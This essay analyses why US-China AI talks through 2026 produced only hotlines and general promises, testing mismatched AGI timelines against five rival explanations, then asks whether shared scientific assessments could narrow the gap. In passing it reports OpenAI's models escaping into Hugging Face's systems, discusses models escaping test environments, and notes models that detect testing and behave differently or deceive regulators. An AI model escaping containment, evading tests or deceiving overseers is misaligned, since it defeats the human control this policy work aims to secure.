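Washington, Beijing and London have not published a date for AGI, so any comparison has to rely on the nearest substitutes.

| | Nearest thing to an official forecast | Chance of AGI within five years that would fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Buchanan expected it before January 2029, but Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI disproved | About 58 per cent for Buchanan, perhaps 10 per cent for Krishnan |
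| Beijing | A plan to explore "general AI" by 2030, and a warning in November 2026 about an "intelligence explosion" | Almost any |
| London | Five scenarios for 2030, three of them with AGI, and a warning that self-improving AI has come closer | Almost any, though very low figures fit poorly |

It is unclear whether the gap between Washington and Beijing matters, because the American estimate alone could be anywhere from 10 to 58 per cent. In the two-timeline model, there was no treaty when the leading state's estimate was more than 40 points above its rival's. If Beijing puts the chance at 10 per cent, Washington's estimate could be the same or up to 48 points higher. If Beijing has moved to 30 per cent, Washington's could be anywhere from 20 points lower to 28 points higher, and a lower American estimate would make agreement easier. Washington's timelines are probably somewhat shorter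 than Beijing's, but even for that the evidence is thin. Britain isn't part of the bilateral talks, so only the gap between the United States and China could explain their record.

### Six explanations and what they predict

A mismatch is one of at least six possible reasons why the United States and China have agreed on so little.

| Explanation | When talks should advance | What they should produce |
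|---|---|---|
| Mismatched timelines | When the two forecasts are close together | Measures that are useful at any date, but no limits on future AI |
| Distrust | When cheating would be easy to detect or would do little harm | Statements and hotlines, but nothing that needs inspectors |
| Trade bargaining | When a tariff deal is near | AI clauses in a larger package |
| The American lead | When China is catching up | American refusals to accept limits |
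| Chip controls | When Washington relaxes them | Chinese complaints, or demands for chips in return |
| Domestic politics | When a leader needs an achievement | Promises that are cheap to make and easy to announce |

All six explanations are compatible with a record of hotlines and general statements, so the fact that the agreements are modest doesn't support any one of them over the others. The timing and what each side asks for are more useful evidence. If mismatched timelines were the only obstacle, the leading state should at least say what it would want in return for limiting AI, even if its rival found the demand absurd. A state that would rather race has no reason to state any terms.

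### From Geneva to Busan

According to Fudan University, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start a government dialogue on AI, and officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the meeting stalled, and they recommend sending senior officials together with real technical experts.

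A timeline mismatch would have made the Geneva talks difficult, because Biden's officials had become worried about AGI and Beijing had shown little sign of sharing that worry. But the US chip controls would also have made the talks difficult, and the Chinese complained about those openly. There is no public sign that anyone in Geneva argued about when AGI would arrive.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could agree to this as easily whether it expected AGI in 2027 or in 2060. Neither leader gave up anything he was known to want, and neither asked for inspectors. Biden's wish for a last achievement explains this step better than trade bargaining does, since he had two months left in office and no tariff deal to conclude.

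The following year is a better test of whether the mismatch obstructed talks. Sacks and Krishnan doubted that AGI was close, which put the White House nearer to Beijing's public position than Biden's advisers had been. If the mismatch had been the main obstacle, talks should have become easier, but there was no round of AI talks in 2025. When Trump and Xi met in Busan that October, they dealt mainly with tariffs, rare earths and fentanyl, and the Chinese account only listed AI among several areas with good prospects for cooperation. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the talks planned for September 2026 as the first on AI under Trump.

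This is only moderate evidence against the mismatch as an explanation. Two governments that both think the danger is remote may not bother to discuss it, even if they could easily agree. Trump's return to office does not fully explain the lack of further talks either, because Biden's officials did not hold a second round in the eight months they had left after the Geneva meeting.

### A dialogue inside the trade talks

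Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They agreed even though the White House had, shortly before the visit, accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models by training on their outputs, as Fudan University notes.

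Curi and Caputo reported on 16 September that Washington was willing to talk with China about the dangers they share from AI (*U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). Four days later Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The two sides left chip controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the session as a dialogue under the trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

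Trade bargaining explains this setting better than the other five explanations do, because the same delegations also discussed tariffs. But the setting doesn't prove that either side traded an AI promise for a tariff cut. The trade consultations were held regularly and included senior officials, so the two sides may have simply used the channel that worked.

Leaving chips out of the talks probably made a small agreement easier to reach and a large one harder. Relief from chip controls is the concession Beijing would most likely want in return for a major one of its own, such as allowing inspections of its data centres. An alert system is such a small commitment that neither side had to offer the other anything in return.

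The American lead may explain more about the deal's limits. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the two-timeline model, a leading state with a short timeline will accept a halt if the terms are good enough. Trump has not publicly named any terms, which suggests that his government prefers to race, whatever its timeline. Some of his supporters would also object to a larger deal. The Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* warned against giving up lasting strategic advantages for temporary diplomatic gains.

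Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. AISI's estimate that Chinese models came closer to the best American ones during 2026 fits this explanation. But Biden also wanted talks in 2023, when few people thought China was about to overtake the United States.

### Two texts for one agreement

Xi's state visit ended on 25 September with an agreement on an AI dialogue and an incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the visit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups. The two governments described the AI agreement in nearly the same words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side.

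| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | China "respects the U.S. formulation" |

The first row is not evidence of a mismatch in timelines, because the US administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. The last row is a real but small difference. According to *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), China's foreign ministry was polite about the new term but did not say that China would adopt it. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), the Chinese list of eight results, puts the AI dialogue seventh and uses the ordinary Chinese word for AI.

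Neither government defined "incident", and Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, proposed that the two countries use the November round to agree on what counts as a major risk, which events they must report and how quickly, and what should happen if one of them fails to report. A person involved on the Chinese side told the account that there had been too little time for such details in September.

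What governments argue about when they define an AI incident could show whether timelines matter. Suppose a model escapes from a test environment but does no damage. A government that expects decisive AI soon would want to hear about this, because the next escape might be much worse. One that expects it late might want reports only of actual harm. Distrust would instead lead them to argue about how much technical detail to share and who decides whether an event was serious. The Chinese blogger Wang (王, 2026) describes this second argument in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*. Washington wanted alerts about serious threats to national security, and Beijing did not want the Americans alone to decide what qualified.

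Yuyuan Tantian included escapes among the events to report, so at least one outlet close to the Chinese government takes near misses seriously. That would be surprising if Beijing thought the danger was decades away.

Kratsios wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Yuyuan Tantian, by contrast, had asked that the talks let more countries be heard. This dispute is about who should make the rules. Kratsios could hold his view with almost any timeline, though an official who expected people to lose control of AI within two or three years would probably find it harder to refuse outside help on principle.

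### The round due in November

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two countries to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later, the governments had not announced a separate date for the round or said who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

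Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for more coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control. It mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. On 24 November, Abiri's commentary for the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as set for that month.

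By early December there was no public report of a separate round. Officials may have postponed it or held it privately. Or they may regard the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Wang had written in September that the dialogue would take place there.

Bessent said the leaders had agreed at the meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This new promise would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to other major operations. But the Chinese account doesn't mention military AI, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the promise would work.

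The visible result in November was another general promise, with no sign of the working-level talks that were supposed to define an incident. If mismatched timelines were the main obstacle, November should have gone better than September. *Qiushi* had just published its warning about an intelligence explosion, so Beijing's concern seemed to be growing, and if Washington has the shorter timeline, the gap was probably narrowing.

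Chip controls explain this better. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Beijing may have decided that technical talks could wait. But it did not cancel the summit, and Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the military promise.

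Domestic politics could also have pushed AI down the agenda. The Republicans had just lost ground in the midterm elections. The consultant George Chen, quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thought that a farm deal would help Trump in agricultural states and that agricultural trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips. Trump used part of the hour-long talks to ask for more farm purchases, which left less time for other subjects.

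### Did Mythos move both timelines?

A hopeful explanation of the 2026 talks is that Anthropic's Mythos models alarmed both governments in the spring, and both then expected decisive AI sooner. The order of events fits this explanation, since Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks in May, and the incident channel followed in September.

But in the two-timeline model, moving both timelines by the same amount helps only if both states also fear a shared disaster. If A's estimate rises from 60 to 80 per cent and B's from 10 to 30 per cent, the gap is still 50 points, and without that fear there is still no treaty that both would accept. Suppose instead that each state expects to lose 0.03 of the prize if decisive AI arrives. The terms they would accept are then 0.004 of the prize apart before the change and overlap by 0.008 after it.

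Alarm about an existing danger could have had a larger effect without changing any timeline. If Mythos led each government to estimate its loss from racing at 0.07 instead of 0.05, the range would be 0.036 wide even with the original estimates of 60 and 10 per cent. An agreement after Mythos is compatible with both explanations, so distinguishing between them requires other evidence.

On the American side, the evidence favours existing danger as the explanation. Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to banks, and he later proposed incident alerts, which are useful for existing models. Neither the worry nor the proposal required him to expect AGI sooner than before.

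On the Chinese side, the dates fit this explanation poorly. A Party theory magazine was still describing AI as a mere tool in June, a month after the Beijing summit. The tone of official writing became more alarmed in late July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Chinese leaders could have changed their minds privately in April, but there is no public evidence that they did.

The summit didn't depend on Mythos either, since Trump had said after Busan that he would visit China in April 2026. Biden and Xi had also agreed to a very similar dialogue in 2023 without any such shock. Mythos probably helped make AI a priority for Bessent, who then ran the talks. There is almost no direct evidence for the stronger claim that it changed both governments' AI timelines at once.

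Wang thinks another event led the two governments to create the channel. Citing CNN, he writes that an American military analyst used a chatbot in the spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly described the ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst noticed the mistake and the military called off the boarding. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before the Manhattan talks.

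The dates do not support him, because the leaders had agreed to hold talks in May and Bessent had spoken of shared risks before the story came out. Officials may have known about the ship much earlier. If so, the talks would be an even clearer example of cooperation caused by an existing danger, since the error came from an ordinary chatbot and someone who trusted it.

### What would settle the question

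US and Chinese leaders or their officials are known to have discussed AI only eight times in three years, from San Francisco to Shenzhen. With six explanations for eight events, almost any explanation can be made to fit. Six of the eight were leaders' meetings, where governments like to announce agreements whatever their reasons for making them. The public texts contain only what both sides were willing to publish, so they omit any proposal that one side rejected.

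A timeline mismatch should matter most for a treaty that limits AI development, and neither government is known to have proposed one. The record therefore can't show whether a mismatch would block such a treaty. The lack of a proposal has several possible explanations. Officials may have expected the other side to dismiss the danger, or thought that nobody could verify a limit, or believed that their own country was better off racing.

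Each government's instructions to its negotiators could distinguish these cases. If American officials considered asking for a limit in 2024 and dropped the idea because they expected Beijing to dismiss the danger, the mismatch mattered. If they dropped it because inspectors could not check Chinese data centres, distrust mattered more. If they never considered it, the American lead or a preference for racing would be the better explanation. Each government's own forecasts from before the talks would also help, if they covered both when decisive AI might arrive and what it would do.

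Those papers may stay secret for decades, but behaviour could provide some evidence sooner. For example, Washington could offer Beijing a modest payment for accepting inspections that would begin only after a distant milestone. If Beijing refused, it would probably be because it distrusted the inspectors or the promise of payment, or didn't think the milestone was distant.

The tariff truce offers another test. It runs until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. If the truce collapses but the AI talks continue, trade bargaining will look less important as an explanation for the talks. The Pentagon's report on AGI, due by 31 January, could show whether American timelines have shortened, and that could be compared with what Washington asks for next. Because the two dates are only three weeks apart, it may be hard to tell whether trade or timelines caused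 any change in the talks early in 2027.

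## Whether shared scientific assessments could narrow the gap

The US and Chinese governments keep most of their thinking about AI timelines private, but they can read the same reports. In talks on the ozone layer and the climate, governments have relied on shared scientific assessments, written by experts whom several governments have named or accepted. They have had such assessments of AI since 2024. A good one might bring state A's estimate of 60 per cent and state B's estimate of 10 per cent close enough together for a treaty, but it might also leave the gap unchanged or widen it.

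### One report and two priors

Under Bayes' rule, a rational reader updates the odds of a claim by multiplying them by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the two-timeline model, A's odds that decisive AI will arrive within the term are 3 to 2, and B's are 1 to 9. Suppose a panel publishes results that are four times as likely if decisive AI is coming within the term as if it is not, and both governments accept that ratio. A's odds rise to 6 to 1, and B's rise to 4 to 9.

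| Evidence that both accept | A's probability | B's probability | Width of the bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | none |
| One report pointing to an early date | 86% | 31% | none |
| Two such reports | 96% | 64% | 0.02 |
| One report pointing to a late date | 27% | 3% | 0.04 |

The first report, which points to an early date, makes a treaty harder to reach. Both governments revise their odds by the same factor, but the gap between their probabilities grows from 50 points to 55. A second report of equal strength brings them close enough to agree, provided that it contains new evidence. Two annual reports that cite the same test results count as one. If the first report instead points just as strongly to a late date, a treaty becomes possible immediately, because A's probability of an early date starts much higher than B's and falls further.

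With enough evidence, governments' initial beliefs about AI timelines should stop mattering. The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962) that two people's forecasts eventually converge if they agree on which events are possible. The result does not apply to a government that gives decisive AI no chance, and no report could change that government's estimate.

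The usual argument for convergence also assumes both sides know what evidence to expect under each hypothesis. Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz dropped this assumption in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016). They showed that two rational people who are unsure how to read the evidence may never agree, even with an endless supply of it.

Suppose governments A and B both learn that new models pass 70 per cent of a very long series of tests. If they had known beforehand that a pass rate of 70 per cent meant decisive AI was near and 40 per cent meant it was not, they would now agree. But they may not know what pass rate to expect in either case, so they can only judge how likely a 70 per cent pass rate would be in each. Suppose both think it is three times as likely when decisive AI is near. If A initially put the chance that decisive AI is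 near at 60 per cent and B put it at 10 per cent, A's estimate rises to 82 per cent and B's to 25 per cent. More of these tests won't help, because both governments already know the pass rate.

They may also draw opposite conclusions from the result. B might think that progress towards decisive AI would show up in factories, and that a high pass rate mostly means developers are training models for the tests. If B therefore considers the result three times as likely when decisive AI is far off as when it is near, its estimate falls to 4 per cent while A's rises to 82 per cent.

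Acemoglu and his colleagues found that even a tiny amount of doubt about how to read the evidence can leave a large disagreement, depending on how likely each party thinks a badly misleading test is. The disagreement can survive if they consider such a test merely unlikely, but it shrinks away if they consider one practically impossible. AI tests have given misleading results often enough for the first view to be reasonable.

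### What the AI assessments say about timing

The International AI Safety Report, which began at the Bletchley summit, is the older of the two main assessments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Its first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), drew on experts from 30 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, according to The Independent's *AI experts 'uncertain' on technology's future, report says*. The experts could not agree whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and knew of no agreed method for predicting the pace.

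The interim edition forecast that, if trends continued, by the end of 2026 some models would use 40 to 100 times as much computation as the largest models published when it was written, along with techniques 3 to 20 times more efficient. Computation has since become a poorer guide to capability, so even with a perfect forecast of it, two governments could not have worked out when to expect decisive AI.

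The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, commissioned by the 30 nations at Bletchley and written by 96 experts, appeared on 29 January 2025. Its organisers soon decided that the field was moving too fast for one report a year and began to publish shorter updates (PR Newswire, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The October update covered capabilities, and the November update reviewed technical safeguards and risk management (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025).

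The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026. It uses scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and describes all four as plausible by 2030. In the scenario where progress stalls, AI in 2030 can quickly do tasks that take people hours, but still needs people for detailed prompts and review. Advances in 2026 have ruled out that scenario.

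The other assessment comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel must produce an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, with shorter briefs as issues arise, but it may not tell governments what to do. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years from February 2026. Two are from the United States, two from China and one from Britain. Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

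The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's first publication, found that improvement in AI had not slowed and might be accelerating. It cited an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. The report sorted future developments into the short, medium and long term, with self-improving agents in the long term, but gave no years for any of them.

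In September the panel published a brief on the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

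| Assessment | United States | China | Future pace of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interim Report*, 2024 | Experts took part | Experts took part | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid |
| First full *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Helped to commission it | Helped to commission it | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Declined to back it | Backed it | Four scenarios, all plausible by 2030 |
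| United Nations preliminary report, 2026 | Voted against the panel's members | Voted for them | Three stages without years |

Neither body has given a date or a probability for AGI or decisive AI, so a government that puts the probability at 60 per cent and one that puts it at 10 per cent can both cite these reports without misquoting them.

The resolution that created the UN panel also limits it to non-military matters, so its members can assess how fast AI is improving but not whether AI could find hidden missile launchers or disable an enemy's command system. B might accept everything the panel publishes and still doubt that AI would be decisive.

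Both bodies could say more about timing. In its section on the economy, the United Nations panel reports estimates of AI's effect that range from less than 1 per cent extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. It then cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, whose median estimate of AI's contribution to American productivity growth was roughly 1.2 per cent a year. It could report a survey on AI timelines in the same way.

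The panel's mandate covers disagreements as well as agreements, so it could publish the full range of its members' estimates of when AGI will arrive, along with the reasons for the earliest and latest. Readers would then learn whether the experts differ about the technology or about the meaning of AGI. A single consensus figure would probably be a mistake, because the experts disagree.

### What made environmental assessments influential

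Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson (2006) collected case studies in *Global Environmental Assessments* to find out why governments act on some scientific reports and ignore others. They concluded that an assessment's influence depends on whether its audience finds it salient (relevant to a decision they face), credible (scientifically sound) and legitimate (produced by a fair process that took account of their interests). The same report can therefore influence one government but not another, and steps that improve one of these qualities may damage the others.

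Through the 1970s and early 1980s, separate national bodies published conflicting estimates of the damage that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were doing to the ozone layer, so each government could cite the one it preferred. In the mid-1980s the World Meteorological Organization, NASA and several other agencies produced a joint assessment with about 150 scientists. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), argues that this assessment played an important part in the agreement that followed.

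Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. Industrial countries first promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The protocol also required governments to review its limits at least every four years with advice from expert panels. By 1990 the evidence was stronger, and governments agreed to stop using those CFCs by 2000. An AI treaty could schedule similar reviews, although four years is a long time in AI.

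The ozone case was also unusually easy. A small number of companies made CFCs, substitutes were in development, and the protocol's trade restrictions made it costly to stay outside, so it is hard to say how much of the protocol's success came from the science.

In climate science, a wide range of estimates persisted for decades. In 1979 an American panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees Celsius. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave the same range in 2013 and did not narrow the likely range, to between 2.5 and 4 degrees, until 2021. Governments negotiated and signed several climate treaties in the meantime without needing a precise figure. But emissions kept rising, partly because governments that accepted the science still disagreed about who should pay.

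The IPCC assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely", which means a chance of at least 66 per cent. If the AI assessments did this, "plausible" could no longer mean both 5 per cent and 80 per cent. Governments also approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes them harder to disown. The UN cannot review or approve the AI panel's findings. This protects the panel's scientific independence but gives governments less of a stake in the result. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, calls the balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility a "fragile equilibrium" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

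### Why governments discount foreign experts

The United States objects mainly to the panel's legitimacy. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that America's allies voted in favour, along with China and Russia. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

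The features that make the panel legitimate to most of the world may also make it less relevant to Washington. China asked the panel to treat help for countries with less AI capacity as a "core issue", and the preliminary report covers farming, education, neglected languages and child safety at length. These topics matter to most UN members, but an American official preparing to negotiate a limit on frontier AI would find little in the report about where to set it.

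The UN AI panel's credibility is also under challenge. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports links between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. Ukraine had earlier objected to the Russian member because of his ties to a state-owned bank. Britain urged the members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling differences of opinion. Published rules would help outsiders judge whether conflicts of interest had affected the findings, though they would not remove those conflicts.

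Governments are sometimes right to distrust foreign experts. Around 1990, an American estimate put methane emissions from India's rice fields at about 38 million tonnes a year, based largely on measurements made elsewhere. Indian scientists then took measurements in India's fields and found roughly a tenth as much. After such an experience, a government will reasonably want its own scientists to take the measurements.

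Chinese experts use the AI assessments. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian cites the International AI Safety Report to argue that China and the United States should cooperate against AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. She uses it as evidence of AI's dangers, not of how soon AI will advance. Her co-author Lu Chuanying considers the arrival date of AGI unpredictable, and the report's four scenarios would do little to change that view.

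### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Even an assessment that everyone trusts may give only a wide range. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested the effect of such uncertainty in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, using 400 students in Germany in groups of ten. Each player could give up to 20 chips to a common pot. Ten of the chips cost the giver 10 cents each, and the other ten cost 1 euro each. Every chip in the pot paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, every player lost 15 euros. This shortfall represented crossing a dangerous climate threshold. Players could first propose a group target and pledge their own contributions, but neither was binding.

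When the players knew that the threshold was 150, most groups reached it. Other groups knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. They still proposed targets and made pledges, but most gave fewer than 100 chips, so they had no chance of avoiding the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which Barrett and Dannenberg varied between 10 and 20 euros, made little difference.

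The collapse happens because uncertainty about the threshold gives each player much less reason to contribute. If a group is about to reach a known threshold exactly, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves 95 cents, net of the 5 cents it would have returned, but loses 15 euros. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who gives it. The same chip is worth 2 euros to the whole group, twice what it costs. Each player therefore gains by giving less, even though all of them would be better off if everyone gave everything.

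In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges and found that behaviour changed sharply at a certain width. With the payments above, a player gains by giving an expensive chip only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips, so halving it from 100 to 50 would leave the incentive to free-ride in place. An AI assessment could likewise make scientific progress for years without changing what any government does.

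Two states have less reason to free-ride than ten players, but the width of the assessment's range still affects whether they stop. Suppose each further step in AI capability is worth 1 unit to the state that takes it, and each state would lose 15 if either crossed a dangerous level. If the assessment places that level somewhere in the next 10 steps, the first step has a 10 per cent chance of crossing it. A state considering that step expects to lose 1.5 by taking it, so it stops without a treaty. If the range is 20 steps, the state expects to lose only 0.75 and goes ahead, although the two states' combined expected loss is 1.5. A treaty would help most in this case. At 40 steps, even the combined expected loss is only 0.75, so neither state has a reason to ask the other to stop.

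Barrett and Dannenberg's players all accepted the same range. Governments with mismatched timelines have the further problem that each can choose the part of the range it likes. An assessment that put the chance of decisive AI within five years between 10 and 60 per cent would leave A's and B's positions unchanged. But an assessment that ruled out only figures below 20 per cent would help a great deal, because B's best offer would then meet A's minimum. Ruling out one extreme may therefore do more to help the two sides agree than estimating the middle accurately.

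### Forecasts and intentions

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that as crises speed up, "aligning forecasts becomes more important than aligning intentions". She means forecasts of what a particular action would lead to, such as how a rival would respond to a blockade or sanctions. AGI itself might help produce these forecasts. Even partial agreement about likely consequences, she argues, would give diplomats something to work from.

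Her argument carries over fairly well to timelines. Two rivals can write down their forecasts, compare them, and later check them against events, even though reading a report will not give them the same goals and neither can know the other's intentions. Her hope that AGI would do the forecasting does not carry over, because the governments need the forecast before AGI arrives.

Kreps assumes a moderate level of transparency, in which the main governments and rival companies can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability. Developers could keep their designs and training data secret, and nobody would have to accept inspectors. She admits that a state may lose out if it opens up and its rival does not, and that China might see secrecy as an advantage. She therefore proposes small, verifiable steps, including hardware audits and monitoring of energy use.

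Developers now meet this condition less well than she hoped. According to the United Nations panel, leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed risk limits they set themselves, and government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The companies also design most of the safety tests. The most useful evidence about timelines, such as the share of a laboratory's research that AI now does, may be out of date by the time it reaches independent scientists. The panel calls this an evidence dilemma, because policymakers who wait for good evidence may get it too late to act.

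A shared assessment with a better view inside American laboratories would also give Beijing information about the American lead. To limit this, the assessment could report ranges or combine figures from several companies, but there are so few leading laboratories that a rival could probably work out a lot from the combined figures.

Greater agreement about timelines could make the situation more dangerous. If an assessment convinced both governments that decisive AI was close, each would find the other's promises harder to trust, and a government that had been ignoring the race might join it. The experts would know this and might be tempted to word their findings for political effect. They should resist, because a panel that did this even once, whether to calm governments or frighten them, would lose the credibility that made it useful.

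### Joint tests and indicators agreed in advance

Governments could also produce some of the evidence together. Xiao proposes joint Chinese and American discussions of AI evaluation and safety testing. The two countries could begin with open models, which each can run on its own computers. If both obtained the same results, neither would have to trust a foreign expert. The tests would show only what released models can do, not when decisive AI will arrive. The United Nations panel also warns that models may have memorised the answers to a test, or may detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

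States could go further and share a computer model, as they did for acid rain. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna. Its scientists built a model that calculated where Europe's sulphur pollution would fall and what reducing it would cost. Negotiators from both halves of Europe used the model in preparing a sulphur treaty in 1994. Kreps suggests something similar for crises, with separate simulations that use common input assumptions and output formats. A model of AI progress would be far less reliable than one of sulphur, but it could show which assumption causes most of the disagreement.

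Unofficial talks can deal with definitions, which matter because a large part of a timeline gap can come from two officials using "AGI" to mean different things. Tsinghua's security centre and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019, and each has published three reports on terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues.

Experts can also agree on dangers without agreeing on when they might arise. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 government and company documents from the two countries and finds at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. It uses documents collected by April 2024, before Trump cancelled Biden's main order on AI, and does not compare timelines. The paper also describes a meeting in Beijing where scientists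 from several countries agreed on "red lines", such as AI that copies itself without permission or deceives regulators. Such red lines can be useful whether a model is likely to cross them next year or in 2045.

The most promising way to narrow the timeline gap itself is to agree beforehand on what a future result would mean. This directly addresses the problem Acemoglu and his colleagues identified. Suppose the two governments choose an indicator, such as an AI system completing a month-long research project without help in a test both can observe, and set a one-year deadline. They agree that if decisive AI will arrive within the term, there is a 60 per cent chance of such a system appearing by the deadline, and that if decisive AI won't arrive within the term, the chance is 5 per cent.

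If the system appears, A's estimate rises to 95 per cent and B's to 57. If it does not, A's falls to 39 per cent and B's to about 4. Either way the gap drops below 40 percentage points, and a narrow bargaining range opens. The result can shift both governments' estimates because they committed to an interpretation of it before either knew what it would be.

The indicator could not be something both governments already expect to see within the year. Each might also insist on odds that favoured its own view, and a government that disliked the result could claim the test was flawed. But unlike a milestone trigger, the indicator would not oblige anyone to act, so a sceptical government would have less reason to dispute its wording.

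### How to tell whether an assessment has worked

Estimates that both governments recorded before and after reading a report would be better evidence of its success than favourable quotations in speeches, because officials can quote a report that has not changed their minds. The estimates would have to cover the same event and the same years, and give separate figures for whether AI will reach a certain capability and whether that capability would be decisive.

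If officials change their timeline estimates after reading a shared scientific assessment, the cause might be something else, such as a new model released in the same month. To test this, a government could give the report a few weeks early to a randomly chosen half of a group of officials and compare their estimates with those of the other half. Each government could do this privately and share only the average change. The group should include some officials who could block a treaty, since a change in technical advisers' views may never influence them.

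The UN panel's comprehensive report in 2027 would be a good opportunity to try it. Even a small change in B's estimate would be worth looking for, because it could make a treaty possible while B still says publicly that decisive AI probably won't arrive within five years.
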